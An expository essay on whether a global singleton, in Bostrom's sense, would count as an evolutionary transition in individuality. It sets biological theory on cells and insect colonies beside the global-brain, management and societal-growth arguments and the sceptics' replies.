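# Would a Singleton Be the Next Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality?

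## What a singleton is, and what biologists call a transition in individuality

In writing on humanity's long-term future, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In evolutionary biology, a transition in individuality is a change in which units that used to live and reproduce on their own become parts of a larger unit, and natural selection comes to act on the larger unit as a whole. In past transitions, genes joined into genomes, cells into animals and plants, and insects into colonies. Some writers expect another transition, in which humanity as a whole or a population of AIs becomes a singleton.

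Herbert Spencer compared human society to an organism in the nineteenth century. The comparison later fell into disrepute but has since returned. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, point to two decades of publications proposing that human society is, or may become, a level of organisation above the individual human. The idea of a singleton has a separate origin in philosophy.

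### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that the agency at the top could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

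A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, if nothing else were powerful enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for two cases that need no government. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values, and those values, together with everybody who holds them, make up the "agency" in a broad sense. In the other, a moral code spreads until everyone follows it. The code requires followers to give one another preferential treatment, so once enough people have adopted it and can check who complies, holdouts do better by joining. For this to count as a singleton, Bostrom says, the code has to prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society, so a universal rule against theft would presumably not qualify.

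A singleton could also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could choose the singleton's goals. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and people might hardly notice it from day to day. It might even use evolutionary methods to increase the diversity inside its borders, if diversity served its goals. For Bostrom, all forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race or a destructive scramble to colonise space. He thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, partly because human polities have tended to grow larger.

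The definition of a singleton doesn't mention ancestry or offspring. A world parliament created next year would qualify immediately if it had the two powers. Biologists, however, look mainly at ancestry and offspring when they decide whether a transition in individuality has occurred.

### From cells to an animal, from insects to a colony

When a cell that lives alone divides, the two daughter cells usually separate. In the lineages that led to animals and plants, they stuck together, so that a small clump grew from a single founder cell, as Bourke describes in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023). According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015), the advantages of clumping include protection from predators and more efficient use of the substances that cells release around them. The cells in the clump were also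 nearly identical genetically, because they all descended from the founder and few mutations had accumulated over so few divisions. A cell that stopped reproducing and worked for its neighbours therefore lost nothing in evolutionary terms, provided the neighbours reproduced enough to make up for it, because their offspring carried the same genes as its own would have.

That made specialisation possible. In some volvocine algae, which live in small colonies, large cells reproduce while small cells beat their whip-like tails to keep the colony afloat. This division is advantageous when a cell that puts all its effort into one task achieves more than twice what it would with half. In animals, cells are so specialised that most cannot found a new animal. A liver cell can divide, but its line ends when the body dies. Only eggs and sperm contribute to the next animal, which again starts as one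 cell.

An insect colony starts with a solitary female who mates with one male, makes a nest and raises her young there. A grown daughter can leave and breed, or stay and help her mother raise more siblings. Whether staying pays depends on relatedness, written *r*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far two animals share the genes that matter. Clones have an *r* of 1. A mother and her offspring have an *r* of 0.5, and so do full siblings. (In ants, bees and wasps the sibling figure is an average. Males hatch from unfertilised eggs, which makes a female's *r* 0.75 to a sister and 0.25 to a brother.)

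The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the general rule that a gene for helping spreads when *rB* > *C*, where *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *B* is the number of extra offspring its relative has as a result. The daughter in the nest is as closely related to her full siblings as to her own offspring, with an *r* of 0.5 for both, so *r* cancels out. A gene for staying therefore spreads if she adds even slightly more than one sibling for each offspring she gives up. With a second father, she would need to add more, since many of the siblings would be half-siblings, with an *r* of only 0.25. Consistent with this, West and colleagues report that insect societies of this kind have arisen only where offspring stayed to help a parent who mated with one partner for life or reproduced without sex.

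If the advantage holds for enough generations, the helpers become a permanent caste. They develop as workers while still immature and lose the ability to mate. Among the higher termites, workers and queens depend on each other, because workers cannot produce offspring and queens cannot feed or rear theirs. Biologists often call such a colony a superorganism, a group of organisms so integrated that it acts like a single organism. They disagree about how abruptly permanent worker castes evolved. Jacobus Boomsma argues that whole cohorts of daughters became workers at once, in families already closed to outsiders. Bourke suspects that the change was gradual, and points out that the workers of bumblebees and some wasps still have the organ for storing sperm.

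The parallel between the animal and the colony is limited because the cells of an animal are related by an *r* of 1 and the members of a colony by an *r* of 0.5. It makes no genetic difference which cell in a clone becomes an egg, but it matters to a worker who becomes the queen. If her sister takes over the nest, the worker goes from rearing siblings, at 0.5, to rearing nieces and nephews, at 0.25 or 0.375 depending on the species. Bourke concludes that insect colonies had potential conflicts from the start that the first animals never faced.

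### What counts as an individual

West and colleagues define the end state of a transition by two conditions. First, the parts, which could once replicate independently, can now replicate only within the larger unit. Second, conflict inside the unit is slight enough that a biologist can treat the whole as a single individual whose traits serve its own reproduction. A species can meet one condition and fail the other. Social aphids have little internal conflict, but their breeding females can still breed without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on each other completely, yet between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, far more than a colony can use. The first condition concerns only dependence among the parts of the unit. A lion's cells depend on each other in this sense, but the lion's need for zebras to eat, and the zebras' need for grass, do not count.

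Other biologists describe the same end state in terms of selection. A Darwinian population is a set of things that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, so that natural selection can act among them. Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) gives honeybee colonies as an example. Colonies vary, they produce new colonies, and a new colony resembles its parent because it descends from the same queen. The bees within a colony still vary, as do the cells within each bee, but selection now also acts among colonies.

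Biologists also use the term "major evolutionary transition" for changes that do not have this result. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made the phrase famous with their 1995 book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which listed eight. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives the list: replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and protein, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, colonies, and human societies, where the great novelty was language. In an article with the same title as the book, the philosopher Samir Okasha finds that it characterises transitions in two separate ways, as a change in how organisms store and transmit information, and as the loss of independent replication, when formerly separate units come to replicate only as part of a larger whole. Language meets only the first description, since people who share a language still have their own children.

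Leo Buss (1987) and later Richard Michod used a narrower idea, the appearance of new units of selection, which Michod prefers to call "evolutionary transitions in individuality". Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, compares eight versions of the list. Complex cells, multicellular life and insect colonies appear on all eight, language on three and the genetic code on two. Herron would remove everything that does not produce a new population of evolutionary individuals, and Okasha agrees, arguing that a general theory needs cases that are alike. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, defends the double definition as "a feature rather than a bug". This defence has some merit, because a new kind of individual may require a new kind of inheritance. For example, a body with skin and nerves needs a way for skin cells to produce more skin cells,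 which means passing on a cell's type along with its DNA.

Even so, a major transition in the broad sense need not produce a new individual, and the comparison with a singleton depends on the narrow sense. If computer networks have changed how people transmit knowledge as deeply as language did, that would be a major transition in the broad sense, but it would not settle whether humanity had become an individual.

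### Relatives and strangers

Animals formed from groups of related cells, and insect colonies from groups of related insects. The complex cell, the kind with a nucleus that makes up every animal and plant, formed from the union of two unrelated microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The bacterium's descendants survive inside our cells as mitochondria, which supply the cells with energy. The biologist David Queller, reviewing the 1995 book, called transitions among relatives fraternal and transitions among unlike, unrelated units egalitarian.

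In a fraternal transition the units are alike, so the first benefit is size, and division of labour comes later. Most of the units can give up reproduction because their relatives pass on the same genes. Partners in an egalitarian transition bring different abilities from the start, but neither can stop reproducing, since the other's offspring carry none of its genes. Szathmáry therefore sees kinship as the main control on conflict in fraternal transitions, and fairness in reproduction as the main control in egalitarian ones. A mitochondrion can spread to new hosts only when its host reproduces, so both benefit from the host's reproduction. Human beings fit neither description well, because they belong to one species, as in a fraternal transition, but most of them are not close relatives.

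### Selection at two levels

Biologists call a part's behaviour defection when it benefits the part but harms the whole. Defectors can reproduce more than cooperators within every group and still become a smaller share of the total population. In an invented example, two groups each contain 100 microbes. Cooperators release a nutrient that the whole group can use, and defectors use it without making any. Each microbe leaves 1 offspring, plus 0.02 for every cooperator in its group, and each cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer because making the nutrient uses up resources.

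| | Mostly cooperators | Mostly defectors | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Cooperators one generation later | 192 of 244 (79%) | 24 of 136 (18%) | 216 of 380 (57%) |

Defectors out-reproduce cooperators in both groups, so the cooperators' share of each group falls. But their share of the total population rises from 50 to 57 per cent, because the more cooperative group grows much faster.

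This effect cannot last if the two groups simply keep growing, because defectors gain a little inside each group in every generation and eventually take over both. It lasts only if groups give rise to new groups that differ from one another, so that selection has new differences to act on. Those differences are greatest when each group starts from a single founder. Every group is then all cooperators, who leave 2.8 offspring each, or all defectors, who leave 1 each, and no defector has a cooperator to exploit. An animal that begins as one cell gets this benefit automatically.

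Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. Here *r* is the fraction of the variation in behaviour that lies between the groups, which is 0.36 at the start. A cooperator loses 0.2 and gives 0.02 to each of 100 microbes, or 2 in total. Cooperation spreads because 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, which is more than 0.2. But these groups are still far from being individuals, since defectors still do better than cooperators within them. West and colleagues stress that a big enough benefit can make cooperation spread among distant relatives but cannot by itself complete a transition, which requires almost no conflict within the group. Okasha's version of this requirement is that selection between groups has to outweigh selection within them before groups can evolve adaptations of their own.

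Rainey describes a laboratory version that Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell carried out with two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. They filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures, which look yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and used each of the remaining 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain, which grows faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest wells, the mixture persisted, because selection among wells overcame the green strain's advantage inside them.

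The experimenters did the selecting there, but Rainey argues that an ordinary landscape could do it too. For example, bacteria might form mats at the surface of a pond, where oxygen is plentiful. The mats do not float, so they stay up only by clinging to reeds, which stand too far apart for the mats to merge. When a mat grows too heavy, it sinks, and a cell from another mat settles on the empty reed and starts a new one. The mats now vary, die and leave offspring that resemble them, although no cell has yet evolved any capacity for group life. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings give the group a way to reproduce until it evolves its own.

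Biologists sometimes write about the result of a transition as if it were an agent. West and colleagues call a group that has completed the transition a "fitness-maximizing agent", meaning that its parts cooperate closely enough for a biologist to predict its traits by asking what would help it reproduce. This useful shorthand doesn't require a decision-maker. An oak tree is an individual in this sense, though nothing is in charge of it. A world republic might settle every important question in one parliament, which would make it a singleton. But if its citizens went on having children independently and the republic itself left no offspring, selection would not act on it as a whole, so it would not be an evolved individual.

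## The case that a global singleton would be the next transition

Some writers expect humanity to become both a singleton and an individual in the biologist's sense. In its strongest form, their argument is that whenever living things have managed to cooperate on a larger scale, the larger unit has done well, which is why cells, animals and colonies exist. Human groups have grown in the same way, from bands to states. Trade and communication now connect nearly everyone, and epidemics, financial panics and the threat of nuclear war cross borders too easily for any one state to contain them. They conclude that global controls would benefit everybody and that, if these become strong enough, humanity will live and act as one organism.

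### From Spencer's organism to the global brain

The comparison between a society and a body is at least as old as Aristotle. The Brussels systems theorist Francis Heylighen recounts in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011) that Herbert Spencer built his *Principles of Sociology* on it. Spencer wrote that a society, like a body, grows, becomes more complex as it grows, makes its parts more dependent on each other, and far outlives its members. But he also saw a large difference, which was that an animal's consciousness sits in one small part of it, while every member of a society feels. The comparison fell out of favour partly because rulers had often used it to defend their position. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, for example, calmed a revolt of the plebeians by arguing that the hands should not rebel against the rest of the body.

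In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia whose large staff would keep an index of all human knowledge up to date and open to everyone. Wells hoped that people who shared one memory would come to share a purpose, and that this would bring world peace. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, had a more mystical idea. He held that evolution makes living things both more complex and more conscious, and that a "noosphere", a worldwide network of thought and communication, was forming on top of the biosphere. The Vatican suppressed these views, and Teilhard's main books came out only after his death in 1955. In 1982 the British physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" for an updated version of the idea.

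Valentin Turchin, a Soviet cyberneticist who emigrated to the United States, described the idea in terms of control. The title of his book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) echoes Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, and he called the human superorganism the "super-being", as Heylighen recalls in *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (2021), a conversation with the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Turchin's central concept is the metasystem transition, in which systems join under a new, higher level of control. The nervous system went through several of these transitions. In a simple reflex, a nerve runs straight from a sensor to a muscle. Complex reflexes add a fixed program that links many such nerves, learning adds a way to change the links, and thinking adds another level.

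The formation of a singleton would be a metasystem transition almost by definition, because it would add a level of control above states. But a metasystem transition need not be a transition in individuality, since Turchin's concept requires only a new level of control.

None of this explains why people should join into a larger individual. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress compared the number of neurons in the brain, which he put at about 10 billion, with the Earth's population, which he said would soon be nearly 10 billion. The comparison seems to assume that a new level of organisation appears at around that number. Heylighen dismisses the argument as a coarse analogy and notes that the accepted figure for neurons is now closer to 100 billion.

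### A society that produces itself

Heylighen (2007) tries to supply the missing mechanism in *The Global Superorganism*. He starts from a definition of life by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes that keeps making its own parts. A cell makes its own molecules, and a society makes its own people and artefacts, since people use tools and buildings to raise children and make more tools and buildings.

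A living thing need not reproduce under this definition, and Heylighen remarks that a childless aunt is still alive. This answers the obvious objection that societies rarely have offspring. (He does suggest that Britain's former colonies were offspring of a kind, like vine shoots that take root and then separate, and that global society could one day have offspring on other planets.) It also means that his test differs from the one used by biologists who study transitions, since a society could pass his without ever belonging to a Darwinian population.

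Heylighen argues that only global society as a whole passes this test. A country imports people, goods and knowledge from other countries, so it does not produce all its own parts. The world economy takes in only raw materials and energy and gives off waste and heat, much as an animal does. To develop the comparison, Heylighen adapts a list of functions that the systems theorist James Grier Miller thought every living system must perform.

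| Function | In an animal | In a society |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in matter and energy | Eating, drinking, breathing | Mining, harvesting, pumping |
| Converting them | Digestive system, lungs | Refineries, processing plants |
| Distributing them | Heart and blood vessels | Transport networks |
| Removing waste | Excretion, breathing out | Sewers, smokestacks |
| Sensing | Sense organs | Reporters, researchers |
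| Remembering | Memory in the brain | Libraries, schools |
| Deciding | Higher brain functions | Governments, markets, voters |
| Acting | Nerves that activate muscles | Executives |

The first four rows make up the metabolism and the last four the nervous system. A nervous system keeps important quantities near their proper level. If a person's temperature rises, the body senses the change and sweats until its temperature returns to normal. Heylighen argues that a market does the same job for goods. When copper runs short, its price rises, producers mine more, and the price falls again. The market controls the copper supply, although nobody in the market is in charge of it.

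He asks only whether it is useful to treat society *as if* it were an organism. Strictly speaking, he thinks human society is closer to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can also survive alone, than to an ant colony. He also grants, as he had argued earlier with the psychologist Donald Campbell, that people still compete with each other within their societies.

### Falling friction and the demand for global controls

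The model starts from the idea that firms, technologies and institutions that achieve more with less tend to displace the others. Over time, matter, energy and information therefore move around the world with less and less loss, which Heylighen calls a fall in friction. According to a companion paper, *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, a letter of 10,000 bytes that took a month to arrive by courier travelled at about 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph carried about 3 bits per second, and the best fibre-optic cables of the 2000s carried billions.

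This encourages specialisation. Someone who buys bread cheaply from a distant baker can spend the day on other work, but then depends on the baker. As people and firms specialise, they need each other more. Heylighen sees this combination of specialisation and dependence as a metasystem transition, similar to the one that turned clumps of cells into animals.

Lower friction also lengthens chains of cause and effect. When the first in a row of billiard balls is struck, each ball hits the next a little more weakly until one stops short, and on a smoother table more balls move. Suppose each link in a chain passes on half of the disturbance it receives. Less than 1 per cent is then left after 7 links. If each link passes on nine-tenths, the disturbance takes 44 links to fade that much. A poor harvest in one country now affects production in a second, share prices in a third and jobs in a fourth,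 whereas once its effects would have died out before they reached the border.

Some of the disturbances also amplify themselves. A computer virus spreads to more machines, which spread it further, and share sales that lower the price prompt more sales. Low friction speeds up these processes, but it also speeds up corrections, such as producers' responses to a shortage, so the outcome depends on which speeds up more. Heylighen expects the corrections to win in the long run, because each new danger creates pressure for a new control. When animals evolved a bloodstream, food and hormones moved more easily through the body, but so did microbes, and white blood cells evolved in response. He compares those microbes to international crime, money laundering, and competition between countries that erodes wages and tax revenue. He argues that these problems can only be dealt with by global controls,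 such as transnational crime-fighting agencies, rules for bank transfers and minimum labour standards, and that this is why bodies like the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization have become more important.

The argument is weak where it assumes that society will get a control because it needs one. White blood cells evolved in populations of animals, where some individuals resisted infection better than others and left more offspring. There is only one global society, and needing better controls doesn't ensure that people will agree on them. Heylighen does add the condition that humanity must avoid catastrophe in the short term.

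The companion paper describes one way controls could appear without an agreement. Animals crossing a field flatten the grass, and others follow because the going is easier. At first the animals shape the trails, but once the trails form a network, the network directs the animals. Humans have added lanes and traffic lights. Heylighen thinks the internet will develop similarly. It began as a medium through which people interact, and he expects it to become a "mediator" that directs and eventually controls their interactions, so that people obstruct each other less. Links between web pages would strengthen with use, as connections between neurons do, and software would later choose actions and carry them out.

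In 2007 he expected most of these developments within ten to twenty years, and a superorganism that everyone could recognise by around the middle of the century. Those twenty years are nearly over. Software that learns from its users and acts for them is now common, but cities have not built the automated tunnels he thought would carry goods to people's basements, and there is little sign of the global consensus on values he also predicted.

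### Whether Heylighen's network would be a singleton

Heylighen says that no individual, organisation or machine is in control of the global brain, so it seems to lack the single agency that a singleton needs. He has a theoretical reason to keep it that way. Under a law of cybernetics due to W. Ross Ashby, a controller must be at least as complex as everything it controls. No central controller can be as complex as the whole of society, so it has to delegate. A hospital manager, for example, tells the cleaners which rooms to clean and to what standard, and leaves the rest to them. Heylighen does see a role for government, because markets cannot correct their own failures, such as pollution and speculative bubbles. But in his table governments share decision-making with markets and voters, and he expects global integration to reduce the power of governments.

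He also expects the network to have no lasting rivals. A country that leaves the international system loses goods, technology and knowledge, and falls behind, as Albania and North Korea did. A large bloc could leave together, but he took the Cold War to suggest that one of two blocs always pulls ahead, because small differences in the rate of progress compound, and that the other then opens up to copy it. Communication also leads people to adopt the same standards, because they tend to pick up whatever they encounter most often. If he is right, departures would be rare and usually temporary. But the network may still be unable to stop a member from leaving, and Bostrom's definition requires that ability.

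Bostrom's broader forms of singleton, which rest on shared values or a shared moral code, fit better. Heylighen believes that basic values, including health, honesty, safety, equality and freedom, are nearly universal. But he leaves open how to put them into practice, and governments that all value safety can still aim missiles at each other. Agreement on such general values would not produce the coordinated, goal-directed behaviour that Bostrom requires.

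So the network that Heylighen described in 2007 would not be a singleton. It could become one if the mediator acquired the power to enforce its rules on states. He hints at this when he writes that society as a whole would have to prevent its parts from trading in nuclear weapons, which would require some kind of enforcer.

### Stewart's theory of management

John Stewart, a theorist in the same Brussels research group, gives the enforcer the central role. In *Evolutionary Possibilities* (2017), he argues that complex cooperation is rare in nature, despite its success wherever it appears, because agents seldom receive enough of the benefits and harms that their actions cause to others. When they do, which he calls "consequence-capture", cooperation spreads even among agents who care only about themselves.

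Suppose ten farmers live behind a leaking dyke. One of them could mend it with three days' work, which would save each of the ten, including the mender, one day of bailing. That would save the village ten days in total, but the mender would work three days to save one, so nobody does it. Now add a headman strong enough to collect half a day's work from every farmer. He gives three of those five days to the mender and keeps two. Every farmer, including the mender, is now half a day better off than before, so the repair gets done.

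Stewart calls anyone or anything in the headman's position a manager. A manager can punish free riders and support those whose contributions would otherwise go unrewarded, and it takes a share for itself. His examples range from the RNA that he thinks controlled the chemistry of the first cells to the chief executive of a company and the government of a state. Agents also get back some of the benefits they create by trading favours and helping relatives, but he thinks free riders can take too much of the benefit for these arrangements to support complex organisation.

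The manager may take too much. Stewart thinks managers usually start as plunderers and improve in stages. A plunderer first switches to taking a steady share, which is worth more than a single raid. If it then becomes tied to one group, it can no longer ruin the group and move on. Finally, competition eliminates groups with greedy or incompetent managers, until a manager can do well only by serving its group.

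A manager can also be distributed among the members. In a simple animal, genes found in every cell incline the cells to support each other and attack those that don't cooperate. Shared norms do the same in a tribe. For the animal, this is close to biologists' explanation based on relatedness, since the cells share a manager only because they share their genes. Stewart further suggests that norms and governments could bring about cooperation among unrelated people, as common descent did among cells.

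Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, extends the pattern to the whole planet. He argues that the largest existing units can always gain by cooperating, so the next step is global governance that rewards cooperative nations and restrains the others. The threats of nuclear war and climate change add to the pressure for such governance. In time the global society would learn to set its own goals, make plans and act as a coherent whole. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to a singleton that is also an organism, although Stewart wants it to restrict its citizens as little as possible.

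Stewart also concedes that selection among global societies on Earth cannot produce a good one. Competition between groups completed the earlier transitions, but a planet can have only one global society at a time. He concludes that human beings will have to build a good one on purpose, which weakens his forecast by making it partly a recommendation. Competition between groups also kept managers honest, and a global manager would lack that check. Stewart thinks competition among today's fewer than 200 states is already too weak, and that this is one reason powerful interests can bend governments to their own ends. He would replace competition with rules that bind rulers, in the tradition of Magna Carta and elections, but he says no modern society has fully managed this.

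### Twelve thousand years of larger societies

In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) tried to measure whether human society is moving in the direction these theories predict. Carmel and Ayelet Shavit had earlier compared the origins of several multicellular organisms and insect colonies and found that they followed a similar course. Size (the number of members) increased by many orders of magnitude, specialisation (the division of labour) increased with it, and early on the members became inseparable, meaning they could no longer survive and complete their life cycle outside the group. Carmel then looked for the same three changes in human history over the past 12,000 years, taking only the largest polity at each date and noting when a polity first reached a new order of magnitude in size.

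| When | Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming | Hunter-gatherer bands | 25–40 in a band | 2–4 |
| About 8,600 years ago | Çatalhöyük, Anatolia | At least 3,500 | No sign of an increase |
| From about 5,800 years ago | Uruk, Mesopotamia | About 90,000 at its peak, with its hinterland | More than 10 |
| About 5,100 years ago | Egypt, newly unified | 900,000 | More than 60 by 3,900 years ago |
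| About 2,500 years ago | Persian Empire | 17–35 million | |
| About 2,000 years ago | Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| 1500 | China | More than 100 million | |
| 1982 | China | More than 1 billion | 5,412 in a current US list |

The size of human societies grew by seven orders of magnitude, from tribes of a few hundred to a state of a billion. Carmel found no way to measure inseparability, because almost no data exist on how often people left a society and founded an independent one. Carmel nevertheless judges that inseparability has been nearly complete since the first city-states, because a few weavers from Uruk lacked the skills to start a new city, while a few hunter-gatherers had most of the skills needed for a new band. On this basis, Carmel hypothesizes that human society is undergoing a transition in individuality driven by culture, and predicts, among other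 things, that society's control over its members will increase.

Carmel recorded only new highs and deliberately ignored recessions, which favours the hypothesis because a series of records can never go down. For some two thousand years after the Persian Empire, the largest polities fluctuated between 10 and 100 million people, but the collapses of that period do not appear in the result. Carmel takes the frequent collapse of polities as a sign that the transition is still at an early stage, and compares these polities to the first, short-lived organisms. That may be so, but then growth and collapse both count in favour of the hypothesis. A smaller problem is that some of the increase in occupations comes from better records, because a statistics office that sets out to list every job will find more of them than an archaeologist can infer from the figures on a vase.

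The largest polity's share of humanity matters more to the question of a singleton than its population does. China, the largest state in both 1500 and 1982, contained about a fifth of humanity on both dates, while the world grew from very roughly half a billion people to 4.6 billion. China's population grew tenfold over that period, but it came no closer to including everyone.

Carmel also points out that in animals and insect colonies, the first division of labour was between those that reproduced and those that did not. Human societies have thousands of occupations but no such division. Following the biologist Eva Jablonka, Carmel argues that a cultural transition doesn't need one, because a society can change when its members change their behaviour, without anyone dying out or leaving more children. Carmel also accepts that size, specialisation and inseparability could each increase for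 reasons unconnected with a transition.

### Bostrom's extrapolation

Bostrom makes a shorter argument, from political history rather than biology. People lived first in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances, multinational organisations and forms of international governance. If this trend continues, he argues, it leads to a singleton. The trend is part of why he thinks a singleton is more likely than not to emerge, though he calls the question open.

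Besides the trend, he suggests that support for a singleton could grow as people come to see that they need one to solve global problems. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to maintain. A state or company that gained a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. But cryptography could make strong central control harder, and people might resist a singleton if its drawbacks seemed greater than its benefits. One benefit he lists is that it could steer humanity's further evolution.

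These other reasons matter because the trend towards stronger units stops at the state, if strength is measured by Bostrom's two powers. Each step from the band to the nation state produced a larger unit that could also tax and command its members. Later steps produced units that are larger still but much weaker. The United Nations has nearly every state as a member, but it cannot tax their citizens and has no army of its own.

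Carmel suggests that weaker societies die out or are absorbed by stronger ones. This competition could continue until only one society remained, since two blocs may compete as hard as two hundred states. The quickest way for that to happen would be for one society to gain a decisive technological lead. But then one part would have defeated the others, which is very different from the gradual growing together that Heylighen describes.

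### From ecosystem to organism

The most recent version of the argument centers on technology. In *Humanity as a planetary-scale organism*, Jacob and Pourdavood (2024) propose that people and their machines could be going through a transition from an ecosystem to a single organism. Human-made things now outweigh all living things, and each generation inherits the roads, buildings and cables of the one before. Jacob and Pourdavood call this "material inheritance" and think it could play part of the role that genes play in a body.

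Jacob and Pourdavood explain growing dependence by what the anthropologist Terrence Deacon calls relaxed selection. When the environment supplies something that organisms used to provide for themselves, selection no longer maintains the old ability, so it decays and the organisms cannot go back. They apply this idea to trade. A salesperson in the twentieth century needed a car, and one today needs the internet, so the skills that went with the old way of selling fall out of use.

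Jacob and Pourdavood also compare the past century with the growth of a brain. In a young mammal, neurons multiply first and the connections between them follow. Human numbers rose steeply in the twentieth century, and as that growth slowed, roads, undersea cables and mobile phones continued to spread. The similarity is real, but things that are not developing organisms also grow first and connect later. A new town, for example, has houses before it has a full bus network. Jacob and Pourdavood are wary of simple analogies too. They write that calling the United Nations the planet's immune system is like calling one protein in a bacterium's membrane the bacterium's immune system.

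Jacob and Pourdavood admit that they don't know how natural selection could act on a whole planet. Instead they adopt a proposal by the biologist W. Ford Doolittle that the persistence of a system can be evidence of selection. This is weak evidence when there is only one system, because a planet that has lasted through luck looks the same as one that has lasted because its parts work well together. Jacob and Pourdavood also say it is speculative whether their model describes a living thing. They think an organism needs some sense of itself as a whole, and they find none in today's networks, which mostly amplify particular people and groups. The COVID-19 pandemic was a partial exception, because a large part of humanity exchanged information about a threat to everyone.

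### Dependence without a single agency

The evidence that people have become more dependent on each other is strong, even after allowing for the way Carmel counted. The evidence for a single agency at the top is much weaker, and Carmel's dates suggest that dependence need not lead to one. If people could hardly survive outside their societies more than five thousand years ago, and those societies were already trading over long distances, then extreme dependence has coexisted with many separate governments ever since.

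Heylighen expects hierarchies to flatten as the world becomes more connected, even while global institutions become more important. He cites a law of cybernetics, due to Arvid Aulin, that a system needs fewer levels of command as its parts become better at controlling themselves, and he thinks better communication helps them do this. A singleton would require global institutions to gain authority over states, and neither falling friction nor the division of labour explains why states would grant them that authority.

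## The case that human societies are not becoming organisms

Sceptics accept that human societies have grown and that their members depend on each other more than before, but they doubt that societies are becoming organisms. Some think our ancestors began a transition in individuality that stalled partway, because people kept their own interests and their groups never had firm boundaries. On this view, better ways of restraining defectors might restart the transition. Others think the theory of these transitions doesn't apply to human societies at all, because it explains how reproducing groups evolve, and societies seldom reproduce. If so, a society could become perfectly united and still not be an individual in the evolutionary sense.

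### A transition that may have stalled

The evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns (2007) suggests in *Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition* that humans went some of the way from individual to group and then stopped. In the outline of a planned book, *Hierarchical Selection and the Human Condition*, he describes how people moved from small groups of close relatives into large, dense populations of distant ones. He links many political, economic and religious problems to the tension that followed between individual and group.

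According to Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Stearns sees migration and trade as two of the obstacles. Migration is an obstacle because selection among groups requires groups that differ, and people who move and have children elsewhere make groups genetically alike. In the earlier microbe example, one group had 80 cooperators out of 100 and the other had 20, *r* was 0.36, and cooperation spread. If a representative 25 microbes from each group swap places before they reproduce, the groups have 65 and 35 cooperators, and *r* falls to 0.09. The benefit of cooperating, weighted by *r*, is then 0.09 × 2 = 0.18, less than the cost of 0.2, so cooperation declines.

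Trade also weakens selection among groups by making them depend on each other. A village that buys its salt from a neighbouring village loses its supplier if that neighbour collapses. Stearns also points to divided loyalties, as Carmel reports. Culture favoured cooperation within groups until people belonged to many groups at once, whose interests could conflict. A liver cell isn't subject to such conflicts because it belongs to only one body. Waring and Wood quote Szathmáry's similar conclusion that human groups are "too transitory" for a transition in a purely biological sense.

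### People who cooperate still compete

Twelve years before *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen was more doubtful about a human superorganism. In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995), he and Campbell disagreed both with Turchin, who saw society as a "super-being", and with the control theorist William Powers, who argued that societies have no control systems because they have no single goal and no common perceptions. Heylighen and Campbell thought societies do control their members, in the sense that they get people to act more for the common benefit than they otherwise would, but that this control is weak.

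They trace the weakness to competition among similar individuals, who need the same resources. Trees in a forest compete for light, so each grows taller to avoid its neighbours' shade. They all end up with about as much light as before, but they have used resources to grow their trunks and the wind can topple them more easily. The forest would do better if every tree stayed short, but any tree that did so alone would be shaded by the others. Cooperation among similar animals erodes in the same way, because an animal that takes the benefits without contributing does better than its neighbours.

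Ant colonies have largely escaped this problem because sterile workers can pass on their genes only through the queen, but humans still face it because nearly everyone in a human group can have children. If a soldier dies defending the group, the people who stayed at home share the benefit and go on to raise families. Yet groups in which nobody took such risks would have lost to groups in which some people did. Heylighen and Campbell conclude that people are "profoundly ambivalent" social animals, with some inclinations that serve the group and others that serve themselves. They compare this to males of many monkey species, which can behave dominantly or submissively and learn which to do from their rank.

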